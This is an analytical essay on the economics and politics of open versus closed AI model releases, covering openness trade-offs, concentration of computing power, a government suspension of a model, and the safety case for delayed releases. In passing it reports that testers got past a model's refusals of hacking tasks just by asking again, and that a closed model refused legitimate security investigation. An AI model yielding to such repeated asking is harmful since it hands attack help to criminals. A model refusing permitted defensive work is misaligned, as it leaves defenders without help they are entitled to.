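In the first period the developer sets a fee, f, for each unit of use. It also chooses its openness, η, which measures how much its published weights, tools, documentation and licence terms reduce the work of adapting the model. The deployer then decides how much effort, Q, to put into adaptation. More effort makes a better application, and use rises in step with it. If the deployer earns R per unit of use, its profit is

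(R − f) × Q − c × Q² ÷ (1 + η)

where c sets the cost of adaptation. The most profitable effort is

Q = (1 + η) × (R − f) ÷ 2c

so the deployer does more when the fee is lower or the model is more open.

In the second period, the deployer can stay with the first developer or switch to the entrant. The deployer's experience makes the first developer's model cheaper to adapt by a factor of 1 + kQ, where k is the strength of learning. But the tools and information the first developer published make the entrant's model cheaper to adapt by a factor of 1 + η. Both companies charge the low fee and are fully open in this last period, so the deployer stays if kQ is at least η.

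Openness therefore brings the developer more business now but makes it easier for the deployer to leave later. Xu and colleagues find that the developer will choose one of three strategies:

- **Harvest:** charge a high fee, be fully open, and let the deployer leave.
- **Defend:** charge a high fee, but limit openness just enough to keep the deployer.
- **Dominate:** charge a low fee, so that the deployer uses the model heavily and gains enough experience to stay even though the developer is fairly open.

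### A worked case

In one of the paper's examples, R is 5, c is 1, the fee can be 2.5 or 0.5, and openness can go up to 1.5. Under Harvest, the deployer's effort is 2.5 × 2.5 ÷ 2 = 3.125, and the developer earns 2.5 × 3.125 = 7.81. The developer earns nothing in the second period, so its total is 7.81 however strong the learning is.

Under Defend with k = 0.20, the developer has to reduce its openness to 0.33. The deployer's effort falls to 1.67, and kQ is then also 0.33, just enough to make it stay. The developer earns 4.17 in the first period and 3.75 in the second, or 7.92 in total, slightly more than under Harvest. The same formulas give these profits for three strengths of learning:

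| Strength of learning (k) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **7.81** | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | **7.92** | 7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.26 | 7.81 | 8.80 | **9.49** | 1.41 |

As learning gets stronger, the company's openness first falls sharply and later rises again. Its best strategy changes when the strength of learning reaches about 0.192 and again at 0.237, and the analysis covers values up to 0.267. A very open company may therefore have given up on keeping its customers, or it may be confident that they will stay, and its fee helps to show which.

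Sources disagree about whether customers are tied to one model. Gee puts the cost of switching between paid services at effectively zero. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* calls switching costs substantial, because many customers keep paying several times the price of an open model. Those customers might also be paying for better answers, so the price difference alone doesn't show that switching costs are high. On OpenRouter, most of Llama's customers left within months, which suggests weak learning, at least on a service designed to make switching easy.

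Xu and colleagues propose an experiment to measure how much of a team's skill with one model carries over to a rival. Researchers would give teams different amounts of practice with one model, then ask them to adapt either that model or a rival to the same standard. Suppose unpractised teams need 100 hours for either model, while practised teams need 80 hours for the familiar one and 96 for the rival. Practice has made them 25% more productive with the familiar model (100 ÷ 80 = 1.25) but only about 4% more productive with the rival. A company that downloads a model's weights can keep them forever, but it could still lose some of this productivity gain when it switches to a better model from someone else.

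### When compulsory openness does harm

Suppose a government requires the developer to be fully open from the start. In the example, the developer can then no longer keep the deployer, so it chooses Harvest. Xu and colleagues measure welfare as the profits of all three businesses plus the benefit to the application's users. With the same numbers, their formulas give:

| Strength of learning (k) | Strategy without the rule | Welfare without the rule | Welfare with the rule |
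|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 154.2 | 154.2 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 56.4 | 154.2 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 145.4 | 154.2 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 158.7 | 154.2 |

In the last row, the rule makes the developer raise its first-period fee from 0.5 to 2.5, because it no longer gains from building up the deployer's experience. Although the model is more open, the deployer's effort falls from 5.42 to 3.13. Welfare falls by 13.0 in the first period and rises by only 8.4 in the second, when the deployer switches to a rival that is now easier to adapt. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

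The trap occurs in the model, but only over a narrow range of k. In this example, that range is about 0.257 to 0.267, and the loss is never more than 9%. Where the developer would otherwise choose Defend, the same rule can more than double welfare.

Small changes in the assumptions also remove the trap. The main version assumes that none of the deployer's experience helps it adapt the rival's model. If that experience helps even slightly, with a learning strength of 0.005 for the rival, the rule no longer lowers welfare anywhere in the example. The trap also disappears if published material is less than two-thirds as useful for adapting the rival's model as the main version assumes. In a variant with a high fee of 2.25, an extra running cost of 0.25 per unit of use turns the loss at k = 0.26 into a gain.

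If the rival has to pay to enter the market, the rule's effect depends on the entry cost. A low cost makes a loss from the rule somewhat more likely. At a medium cost, a developer not bound by the rule would limit its openness to keep the rival out and then charge a high fee. In the example, the rule raises welfare in this case by letting the rival in.

### What changes with an open and a closed model

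Xu and colleagues leave out customers who run the weights themselves or rent them from another host. This omission matters a lot because the openness trap depends on the developer being able to raise its fee. Meta could hardly charge five times as much for Muse Spark Open while other companies sell access to the same weights. The trap is therefore a better argument against requiring a company to publish tools and documentation for a service it controls than against requiring it to publish the weights.

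The larger omission is that Xu and colleagues don't analyze a company that offers an open and a closed model side by side. They mention that OpenAI does this, but the developer in their analysis has only one product, about as capable as its rival's. Meta can give away Muse Spark Open and charge for Wonder. If a firm's experience with the open model also makes Wonder easier to adopt, giving away the weaker model can gain Meta a customer for the stronger one. But some customers who would have paid for Wonder will make do with the free model.

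Suppose each Wonder customer brings Meta $10,000 a year in profit. If the free model attracts 50 new Wonder customers but 30 existing customers switch to the free model, Meta gains $200,000 a year. If a stronger free model also attracts 50 but 60 switch, Meta loses $100,000 a year. These invented figures show why a company might profit from publishing a good model and still want to keep it well behind its best one. An assessor could look for this by checking whether the open model improves when the closed one does, and which features the company keeps for paying customers.

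### How a legal definition changes releases

Governments can also influence releases by defining what counts as open. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if the developer charges for the models. Qiu and colleagues model a law that sets a minimum level of openness, from 0 (unreleased) to 1 (everything published, with no restrictions), and penalizes developers whose models fall below it. The penalty can be a fine or the cost of the extra duties.

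A developer that opens its model loses fees and has to pay for documentation and safety work, but it gains reputation and saves on hosting. It prefers to stay closed if the penalty is smaller than

required openness × (fees lost + release costs − reputation gained − hosting saved)

where the amounts in brackets are those for full openness. Suppose the fees are worth 0.5, release costs 1, reputation 0.15 and hosting 0.05. The total is 1.3, so if the law requires openness of 0.5, the developer will comply only if the penalty is at least 0.65. For a model that performs five times as well, every amount is five times as large and the break-even penalty is 3.25. These figures hold the split of revenue between the developer and the firm adapting its model fixed, although in the full model the two bargain over it.

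With a penalty of 1, the developer of the weaker model would open it, while the developer of the stronger one would pay the penalty to keep it closed. A uniform rule could therefore encourage releases behind the frontier without opening any frontier models. Qiu and colleagues suggest a larger penalty for more capable models. But if both the penalty and the required openness are too high, the developer may withdraw its model.

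Developers that do comply usually open their models just enough to meet the definition. If publishing weights is enough, the law will lead few of them to publish their training data too. A law that also requires the data will lead some to publish it and others to give up the exemption. For weak models, a well-chosen rule can benefit both the developer and the firms that adapt its model, because the firms' improvements create more revenue to share. Qiu and colleagues don't include safety risks or competition between several developers, and they assume the values of reputation and hosting, so a government can't use their results to decide where to set the threshold.

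### Whether a selfish motive makes the gift false

A model that a company publishes to make money can still be a public good, though critics sometimes argue otherwise, because the economists' definition does not exclude things done for profit. If a university and a chip maker published identical weights under identical licences, a hospital could do exactly the same things with either copy, so the chip maker's wish to sell chips would not make its copy less valuable.

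A better version of the argument is that the motive affects what the company gives. A company that wants to sell a closed model may publish a much weaker one, write a licence that hinders competitors, or release tools that work best on its own cloud. This is a good reason to look for such limits, but an assessor has already counted them in judging the model's test results, licence and running cost. Marking the release down again for the motive would count the same fault twice.

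In the worked case, the developer always wants the highest profit. At k = 0.20, it restricts openness to get it, and welfare is far below what a rule would achieve. At k = 0.26, it charges a low fee and releases a fairly open model, and welfare is higher than under the rule. Because the motive is the same in both cases, an assessor can't use it to judge whether the public gains. Good intentions don't guarantee a public gain either, since a charity can publish a model that nobody finds useful.

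### Using motive to predict the next release

A company's motive for publishing a model is especially useful for judging whether it will publish another. If the company expects a particular return, it has less reason to continue once it can get that return without publishing or can no longer get it.

| Expected return | Publishing becomes less attractive when |
|---|---|
| Sales of cloud services or chips | Other hosts or chip makers win most of the customers |
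| Cheaper complements | Other companies already publish models that are good enough, or the company starts to sell models itself |
| Customers for a closed model | Too many paying customers switch to the free one |
| Outside improvements | Volunteers and start-ups move to another family of models |
| Political goodwill | The government has granted what the company wanted, or turns against open models |
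| Pressure on rivals | The company has overtaken them and has more to lose from low prices |
| Other firms' computing power | The company has enough chips to serve its own customers |

Meta's position has changed in two of these ways. It now sells access to Wonder, so low prices for AI models help its advertising business but can hurt its model sales. Chinese laboratories also publish strong models that Meta's competitors and customers can use even if Meta publishes nothing. Both changes weaken the case for giving away its best models, but neither rules out releasing more of its weaker ones. Moonshot's reasons could also change if it got enough chips to serve everyone who wanted to subscribe.

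These predictions are uncertain because a company often has several motives, and outsiders can't see which one is decisive. They also apply only to future models, since Meta cannot recall Muse Spark Open. A school counting on a successor in 2028 needs to ask what Meta would gain from releasing it by then.

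## Establishing who controls the most capable systems

Meta alone will decide whether to publish a successor to Muse Spark Open. It also decides who may use Wonder, what they pay and which problems its next model should solve. Critics who say that a few firms control AI are referring to decisions like these. An open release can weaken some of a company's powers but not others, so it helps to check each one separately.

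| Power | Where to look for evidence | What changes for someone who has an open model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse access** | Lists of approved customers, barred countries | Nobody can take the open model away, but the closed one may still be out of reach |
| **Set prices** | Dated price lists | They can stop paying for any task the open model does well enough |
| **Change terms** | Old and new versions of usage and data policies | The closed company's new terms don't affect their copy |
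| **Switch a model off** | Past withdrawals and government orders | Their copy keeps running |
| **Direct research** | Who owns and uses the computing power | They can study and adapt the model, but can't train a frontier one |
| **Use a stronger model privately** | Risk reports, staff accounts, results that no public model could have produced | Nothing |

The developer doesn't always hold these powers alone. A government can order a company to withdraw a model, and a cloud provider can decide whom to rent its chips to.

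### The concentration argument

In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the policy researcher Ben Brooks objected to companies opening only models behind the frontier. By then OpenAI had published gpt-oss while keeping GPT-5 closed, and Meta had hinted that it might charge for its future "superintelligence" models. Brooks thought the two companies were settling on the same policy. He argued that if others followed and the economy came to depend on frontier models, everyone else would have to rent them from a few firms, as they already do with search engines and cloud services, and couldn't inspect or adapt them. He called this "digital feudalism", with workers, small businesses and public agencies who "must rent their digital plows from a handful of companies".

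The argument depends on how much work needs a frontier model. A school whose open model explains fractions well enough doesn't have to rent a better one. The comparison with feudalism is a little strong, since serfs usually couldn't leave their lord's land, while a customer of OpenAI can switch to Anthropic or Google. Brooks's warning applies best where only one or two models can do the work, or where switching is expensive.

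Brooks wants developers to publish frontier models by default, but concedes that this might not be enough. If progress depends mainly on spending more on computing power, only a few rich firms will be able to train such models. Those that give them away may do so only for a time, and may attach restrictive licences.

In *Open (For Business)*, Widder, West and Whittaker (2023) accept that the most open systems let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a model. But the resources to build a large model from scratch, or run one at scale, remain with those who can afford them, nearly always companies. They conclude that openness alone ensures neither democratic access nor meaningful competition. Some companies even strengthen their position through openness, which helps them argue against regulation, set the standards other developers follow, and benefit from volunteers' unpaid work.

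Brooks's argument implies that if Meta published Wonder's weights, businesses would regain much of the control they had lost, because they could run and change the best model Meta sells. *Open (For Business)* implies that they would gain a good deal, but Meta would still decide what to train next, and few of them could afford to train a rival. The AI Now Institute therefore wants governments to invest in public computing power and enforce antitrust law as well as support open models.

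Closed companies lobby too. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (22 July 2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and noted that closed laboratories stood to benefit if those models faced greater scrutiny. Within days, OpenAI had signed the open letter defending such models. A company's position on openness can apparently change within a week, so it is poor evidence of who holds power.

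### Who has the computing power

Computing power is better evidence, because training a frontier model requires a great deal of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity).

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
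|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing power at 10% to 15%. The five together used about 3.5 times as much, which would be 35% to 53%, though Epoch thinks the true figure was probably under half. Others therefore had a large amount of capacity, and a newcomer with enough money could in principle rent some of it.

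Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use and rent the rest, mostly from these companies. SpaceX, which develops its own models, also rents computing power to Anthropic and Google. Companies with some of the best models therefore depend on suppliers, several of which compete with them.

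These figures matter most for who can direct research. In 2025 OpenAI used roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents, about half of its capacity, for research and training. Epoch estimates that a million would be enough for dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. A university that downloads Muse Spark Open gets none of that capacity. It can choose what to ask the model and how to fine-tune it, but it can't test a new design at full scale.

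In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions. He warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do leading research only by joining one of a few secretive laboratories. He proposes a research commons, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, that would give independent scientists large-scale computing power. He admits that even a well-funded commons wouldn't match the largest laboratories' budgets, but hopes that scarcity would push its scientists toward ideas those laboratories overlook.

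### Refusing customers and changing the terms

Companies used their power to refuse access several times in 2026. In April Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking capabilities, and OpenAI was preparing a similar model for a small set of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In June, after a request from the US government, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a few approved customers. In September it said only trusted testers would initially get the strongest cyber capabilities of its Astra model.

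The company may have had good reasons for each of these limits. To judge its power over who gets access, an assessor should ask whether it published its criteria for approving customers and whether a rejected hospital or university could appeal to anyone else.

Changes of terms are easier to miss. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a product's answers when users seemed to be training competing AI systems. Researchers' objections were enough to get Anthropic to reverse it, but people can object only to changes they know about. A customer who suspects a hidden change can ask the service the same set of questions every week and compare the scores. Checking downloaded weights is simpler, because a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, will change if anyone alters the file.

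Anthropic also began keeping customers' data from Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June, for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. It acknowledged that this carried "real costs" with customers. A law firm that had promised its clients immediate deletion would have had to renegotiate, use another model, or run one itself.

A closed service also gets harder to leave with time. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), James Landay points out that the service accumulates a user's history and context, which the user can't take to a competitor. Landay wants people to be able to move that data between platforms. An open model helps only partly, since downloading one does not retrieve the history held by the closed service.

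### The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, the US government issued Anthropic an export control order barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer, as it explained that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed online.

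Anthropic and the government gave different accounts of the reason for the export controls. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details, but that officials seemed to have learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around the model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor, already known software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

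The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Customers began to regain access the next day, 19 days after losing it. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the government. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments.

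For anyone outside the United States, this is probably the most important evidence in the dispute about control. Within hours, and without first publishing its evidence, the government cut off a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Landay sees it as a preview of how governments could use access to closed models as leverage in trade disputes. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

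Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, argues that Anthropic had made the July letter's case on its own behalf. This is only partly true, because Anthropic objected to the evidence and the procedure but did not suggest that customers should have copies of Fable 5.

If customers had held copies of the model, the order could not have stopped those copies from running. But most small organisations would rent an open model from a host, and a government can order a host to stop as easily as it can order Anthropic. Open models best protect organisations that own suitable machines or can move to a host in another country. Many Fable 5 customers could also have switched to another closed model. An assessor could learn how people respond by checking whether use of open models rose during those 19 days and stayed higher afterwards.

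### Who controls the open models

Control within the open ecosystem has changed a great deal, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest record of that change. The researchers obtained Hugging Face's complete download logs from June 2020 to August 2025 and analysed 851,000 models with a total of 2.2 billion downloads. To reduce distortion from automatic downloads, they counted each user at most once a day per model and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. Many of the results also exclude downloads made more than a year after a model's creation.

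They measured concentration in two ways. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) adds up the squares of all the market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares. If four developers each have a quarter of the downloads, it is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and if one developer has them all, it is 1. The Gini coefficient measures inequality among all participants, from 0 (equal shares) to almost 1 (one has nearly everything). If 996 others join the four equal developers and upload models that nobody downloads, the HHI stays at 0.25 but the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.996. The HHI is therefore the better measure of how much the largest developers dominate, and the Gini coefficient of how far small developers are from the leaders.

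By both measures, concentration fell for several years and began to rise again in 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022. Then thousands of volunteers made and shared their own versions of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. Developers outside the top 20 went from about 20% of downloads to more than half, even when a download of an adapted model counted toward the developer of the original.

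| Share of downloads | Up to 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models from companies | 69.2% | 37.0% |
| Models from individual users | 16.5% | 38.7% |
| Models from community groups | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Training data disclosed and available | 79.3% | 39.8% |
| Training data not disclosed | 9.8% | 43.1% |

Chinese organisations overtook American ones in the last year of the data, with 17.1% of downloads of new models against 15.8%. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen accounted for about 14%, so Longpre and colleagues suspect that a new consolidation has begun. The comparison excludes individual users because the researchers did not assign them to countries.

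The growth of community groups partly reflects repackaging. The largest share of downloads of new models, 16.4%, went to lmstudio-community, which converts other developers' models so that they run on ordinary computers. Such groups have some influence because they choose which models to convert first, but they can't decide what Alibaba puts into the next Qwen. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen models, they would have no new ones to convert.

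Developers now disclose less about their data, which affects who controls research because outsiders know less about how to build successors to the newer models. Landay similarly argues that the result is "same concentration of power, different flag" if "open" only means that people can download a model, whether its developer is Chinese or American.

Hugging Face's logs are good evidence of who supplies open models, but not of who has power over frontier models or whether open models restrain OpenAI or Anthropic. Closed models don't appear in the logs, and most of the downloads are of small models.

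### How open models could restrain closed companies

Defenders of open releases reply that a company has little power over customers who can leave. It doesn't matter that Meta alone decides what Wonder costs, they argue, if customers will move to a free model as soon as the price is too high. The open model doesn't even need to be as good. It limits the price of the closed one to

highest price for the closed model = cost of the open model + extra value of the closed model + cost of switching

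Suppose a contract draft from a closed model saves a law firm $10 of work, while a draft from an open model saves $8 and costs 50 cents. Ignoring the cost of switching, the firm will pay up to $2.50 for the closed model's draft, because above that price the open model is the better deal. If a new open model saves $9 at the same cost, the limit falls to $1.50, and the firm gains even if it never uses the open model. But if leaving the closed service would cost the firm $1 per draft, the limit returns to $2.50. If no open model can write the contract, the closed company can charge up to $10, unless another closed company undercuts it.

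A release behind the frontier limits prices most on tasks where the open model is nearly as good as closed ones. Customers with harder tasks also benefit if a closed model's developer charges everyone the same price. But companies usually sell several models, so they can cut the price of a small one that competes with open models and keep the price of the strongest high.

To find out whether this happens, an assessor needs to know how closed prices would have changed without the open release, because AI prices tend to fall anyway as chips and software improve. One method is to compare tasks that open models do well with tasks they do badly. If the cost of a coding task falls by 40% in the three months after an open release, while the cost of a scientific task that open models do badly falls by 25%, the release might explain the 15-percentage-point difference. The evidence would be stronger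 if similar differences appeared after several releases. Closed companies might also relax their terms, for example by keeping data for a shorter time.

There is some evidence that open models have changed how American laboratories behave. After DeepSeek released R1, American laboratories published open-weight models too. In early September 2026, Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models to address complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such complaints might drive customers to open models, and the updates came about five weeks after Moonshot was due to publish the weights of Kimi K3. But Anthropic was also competing with OpenAI and preparing to go public, so the timing alone doesn't show that Kimi K3 influenced the updates.

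Shares of use show that many customers do leave. By November 2026, open models handled 71.7% of OpenRouter's tokens and closed ones the other 28.3%. Closed models cost about four times as much, so they still took

(28.3 × 4) ÷ (28.3 × 4 + 71.7 × 1) ≈ 61%

of the money, compared with more than 95% in mid-2025. Closed companies had lost most of the use on that platform and kept most of the revenue, as one would expect if customers moved their routine work and went on paying for the rest.

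*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that two closed companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, were together earning $105 billion a year by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. This total is a little inflated because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Every other company that mainly develops models, including the Chinese laboratories and Mistral, was earning less than $1 billion a year when last estimated.

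Revenue understates the importance of open models, since their developers earn nothing when someone runs a free copy. The two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, might also have earned far more without open models. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the reply, that open models leave closed companies little power over price. Customers can easily avoid high prices for routine work, but they were paying OpenAI and Anthropic more than three times as much in August as in January. This suggests that they didn't consider open models good enough for a lot of valuable work.

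### Power over applications and power over the frontier

Both sides can find support in this evidence because they tend to look at different markets. Imagine 100 companies that sell legal assistants, each with 1% of the market. The HHI is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, so no company dominates. Each company uses an open model for 90% of its tasks and sends the hardest 10% to one of two closed models, with half the companies using each. Among the models that handle those hard tasks, the HHI is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

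In this example, the open model has spread power over applications. Founders can start a legal assistant without anyone's permission, adapt it to Kenyan or Peruvian law, and keep their clients' routine documents private. But if both closed companies doubled their prices, all 100 would have to pay more or stop taking hard cases. If one closed company started selling its own legal assistant, it could keep its best model for itself, and half of its competitors would have to find another supplier.

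A better open model would reduce the share of tasks that are too hard for open models, perhaps from a tenth to a twentieth. This would benefit customers, but the same two companies would still control the models needed for the rest, including any new kinds of work that only their next models could do. An open release would reduce their power over the frontier itself only if it helped someone else build a model of similar strength. It could do this by including training methods and data, or by letting rivals learn enough from the weights to save much of the cost. Releasing the weights alone would help less, and rivals would still need chips.

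### Models that stay inside the company

An open model can limit the price of a closed one only if the closed one is for sale. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say OpenAI and Anthropic have far stronger models than any they have released. Staff at both were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

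Mills's sources are anonymous, but Anthropic has confirmed part of their account. Its August risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better than its public models at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding, AI agent work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic replied that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

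Some unreleased models are failed experiments that give their developers no power, so it matters whether a company uses the model for its own work. A company could use a private model to solve research problems before outsiders have access to it, or to speed up the development of its successor. If the model made a laboratory's research 20% faster, the laboratory would do 14.4 months' work in a year, and rivals without such a model would fall 2.4 months further behind each year.

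Mills reports that some people want the strongest models to stay inside the top companies, which would sell products made with them in fields such as science and mathematics. Customers might then benefit from a new drug or proof, but the companies would choose which diseases and problems to work on. Developers of open models also couldn't distil these models, because they would never see their answers.

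Public evidence about internal models comes mostly from the companies' own reports and from staff who talk to journalists. An assessor can ask whether independent testers examine a model before the company's staff start to rely on it, and whether the company says when it began using the model and for what. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills had the opposite worry from Brooks, that executives would put profit before safety and release models that ought to stay inside the company.

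## Testing the safety reason for withholding the best model

Companies that keep their best model closed often say that publishing it would be dangerous. If they are right, the gap between their open and closed models protects the public by keeping dangerous abilities from criminals while other people prepare. A company that only wants to sell access could give the same reason. Outsiders can't observe a company's motive, but they can check whether it acts as it would if safety were the reason.

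### How a delay could protect people

A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, as AISI pointed out in July 2026. People who have the weights can also undo a model's safety training, often easily. This isn't always necessary, since AISI's testers usually got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's refusals of hacking tasks by asking again.

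A delay solves none of these problems, but it gives defenders time. People with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses and fix them before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. AISI measured this head start at four to seven months for cyberattacks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If a hospital needed five months to replace its vulnerable software and started on the first day, a three-month gap would leave it exposed for two months, while a six-month gap would give it a month to spare.

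Delaying a model's release by a few months helps much less when the defence takes years. Dario Amodei made this point about biology in Anthropic's July statement, where he fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take several years even in the best case. His example of a fast response is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines. A six-month delay would end long before such a defence was ready. For biological weapons, the safety argument therefore supports withholding the dangerous ability indefinitely, or removing it before publication, more than publishing a few months late.

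It may become possible to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that could make open weights safer, and Thinking Machines Lab is studying whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. If they can, companies will have less reason to withhold a whole model because part of its knowledge is dangerous.

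### What a few months can change

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute show how quickly the danger from cyberattacks can change. In April 2026 a model completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. By December two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network in every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into that network. OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.6 in June, about three months before it introduced Astra in September.

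The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary OpenAI customer could do. They better indicate what an attacker could do with an equally capable open model, because having the weights would let the attacker remove the safeguards too.

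Open models have recently trailed closed ones by roughly three to six months on general tests. Applying that lag to Astra gives a rough idea of when a comparable open model might appear:

| Counting from | Three-month lag | Six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026, when OpenAI announced limits on Astra's cyber abilities | December 2026 | March 2027 |
| 1 December 2026, when the institute published its results | March 2027 | June 2027 |

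The September row measures lag in the usual way, but the December row is more relevant to an organisation that learned of the danger from the published results.

The dates in both rows depend on open models lagging as far behind in hacking as they do in general, although some cyber tests have put the gap at up to seven months. They also depend on open developers being able to reproduce the latest jump in ability, which AISI said it could not predict from its July results. Kimi K3 failed every Chrome attack task, which suggests that open developers may take longer. Someone also has to choose to publish such a model. The dates are therefore useful for planning but aren't a firm forecast.

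Defenders probably shouldn't wait for a firmer one. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. In February the institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the tasks become about 1.6 times as long in three months (2^(3 ÷ 4.7)) and about 2.4 times as long in six (2^(6 ÷ 4.7)).

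### Defenders need capable models too

A delay helps only if defenders can use the time, and many of them can't get the strongest closed models. Companies usually give early access to selected testers, and a small hospital is unlikely to be among them. The hospital may still benefit if its software vendors have access and send it the fixes, but nobody else will repair a program that its own staff wrote years ago.

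Even defenders who have access may find that a closed model refuses to help, as Hugging Face's staff did while investigating the attack on their systems. In its assessment of Anthropic's proposals, the law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that open models remain important for authorised security testing and for work with sensitive data. It finds Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible, but warns that restrictions won't keep advanced abilities from sophisticated attackers. Government hackers may have their own models. Keeping open models behind the frontier is most likely to hold back criminals with little skill or money, and open models are cheap and hard to monitor. A long simulated attack cost AISI's testers about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far.

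Amodei doubts the industry letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Which side benefits more probably depends on the task. The same model can find flaws in a program for both the company that wrote it and a thief, but the company has to fix every serious flaw and persuade its customers to install the update, while the thief needs only one flaw that still works. But the company can start months before the thief if it gets the model first.

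Staged release is meant to give defenders that head start without permanently excluding everyone else. Thinking Machines Lab asks whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. It then aims to choose the most open option the evidence supports, while helping defenders prepare for the next stage. A developer might first give access to hospitals, banks and the maintainers of widely used software, then to researchers, and finally publish the weights. This answers much of the objection about access if the developer includes small defenders as well as famous ones and does eventually publish the weights.

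### How much evidence to ask for

Ben Brooks, who warned of "digital feudalism", favors releasing powerful models by default. In AI Frontiers, he argues that a risk estimate has three parts: how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how confident anyone can be about both. In his view, governments should restrict a model only when the evidence supports a minimum level of confidence, the risk outweighs the benefits, and no less burdensome measure would work. Others can often take such measures. For example, banks can block suspicious payments, and suppliers can control the ingredients of dangerous weapons.

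The difficulty with waiting for confident evidence is that publication can't be reversed. Suppose that publishing a model now, instead of after six months of testing, would bring users $20 million in benefits. There is a probability p that the model would enable $2 billion of harm, and the tests would catch half of such cases. Waiting is worthwhile if

p × 0.5 × $2 billion > $20 million

or if p is above 2%. A fairly small chance of disaster can thus justify a delay, although at 1% the company should publish. These numbers are invented, and Brooks could fairly reply that nobody knows whether the true probability is 1% or 3%. The calculation also justifies only a delay that has an end. If the tests find nothing, the company needs a new reason to keep waiting.

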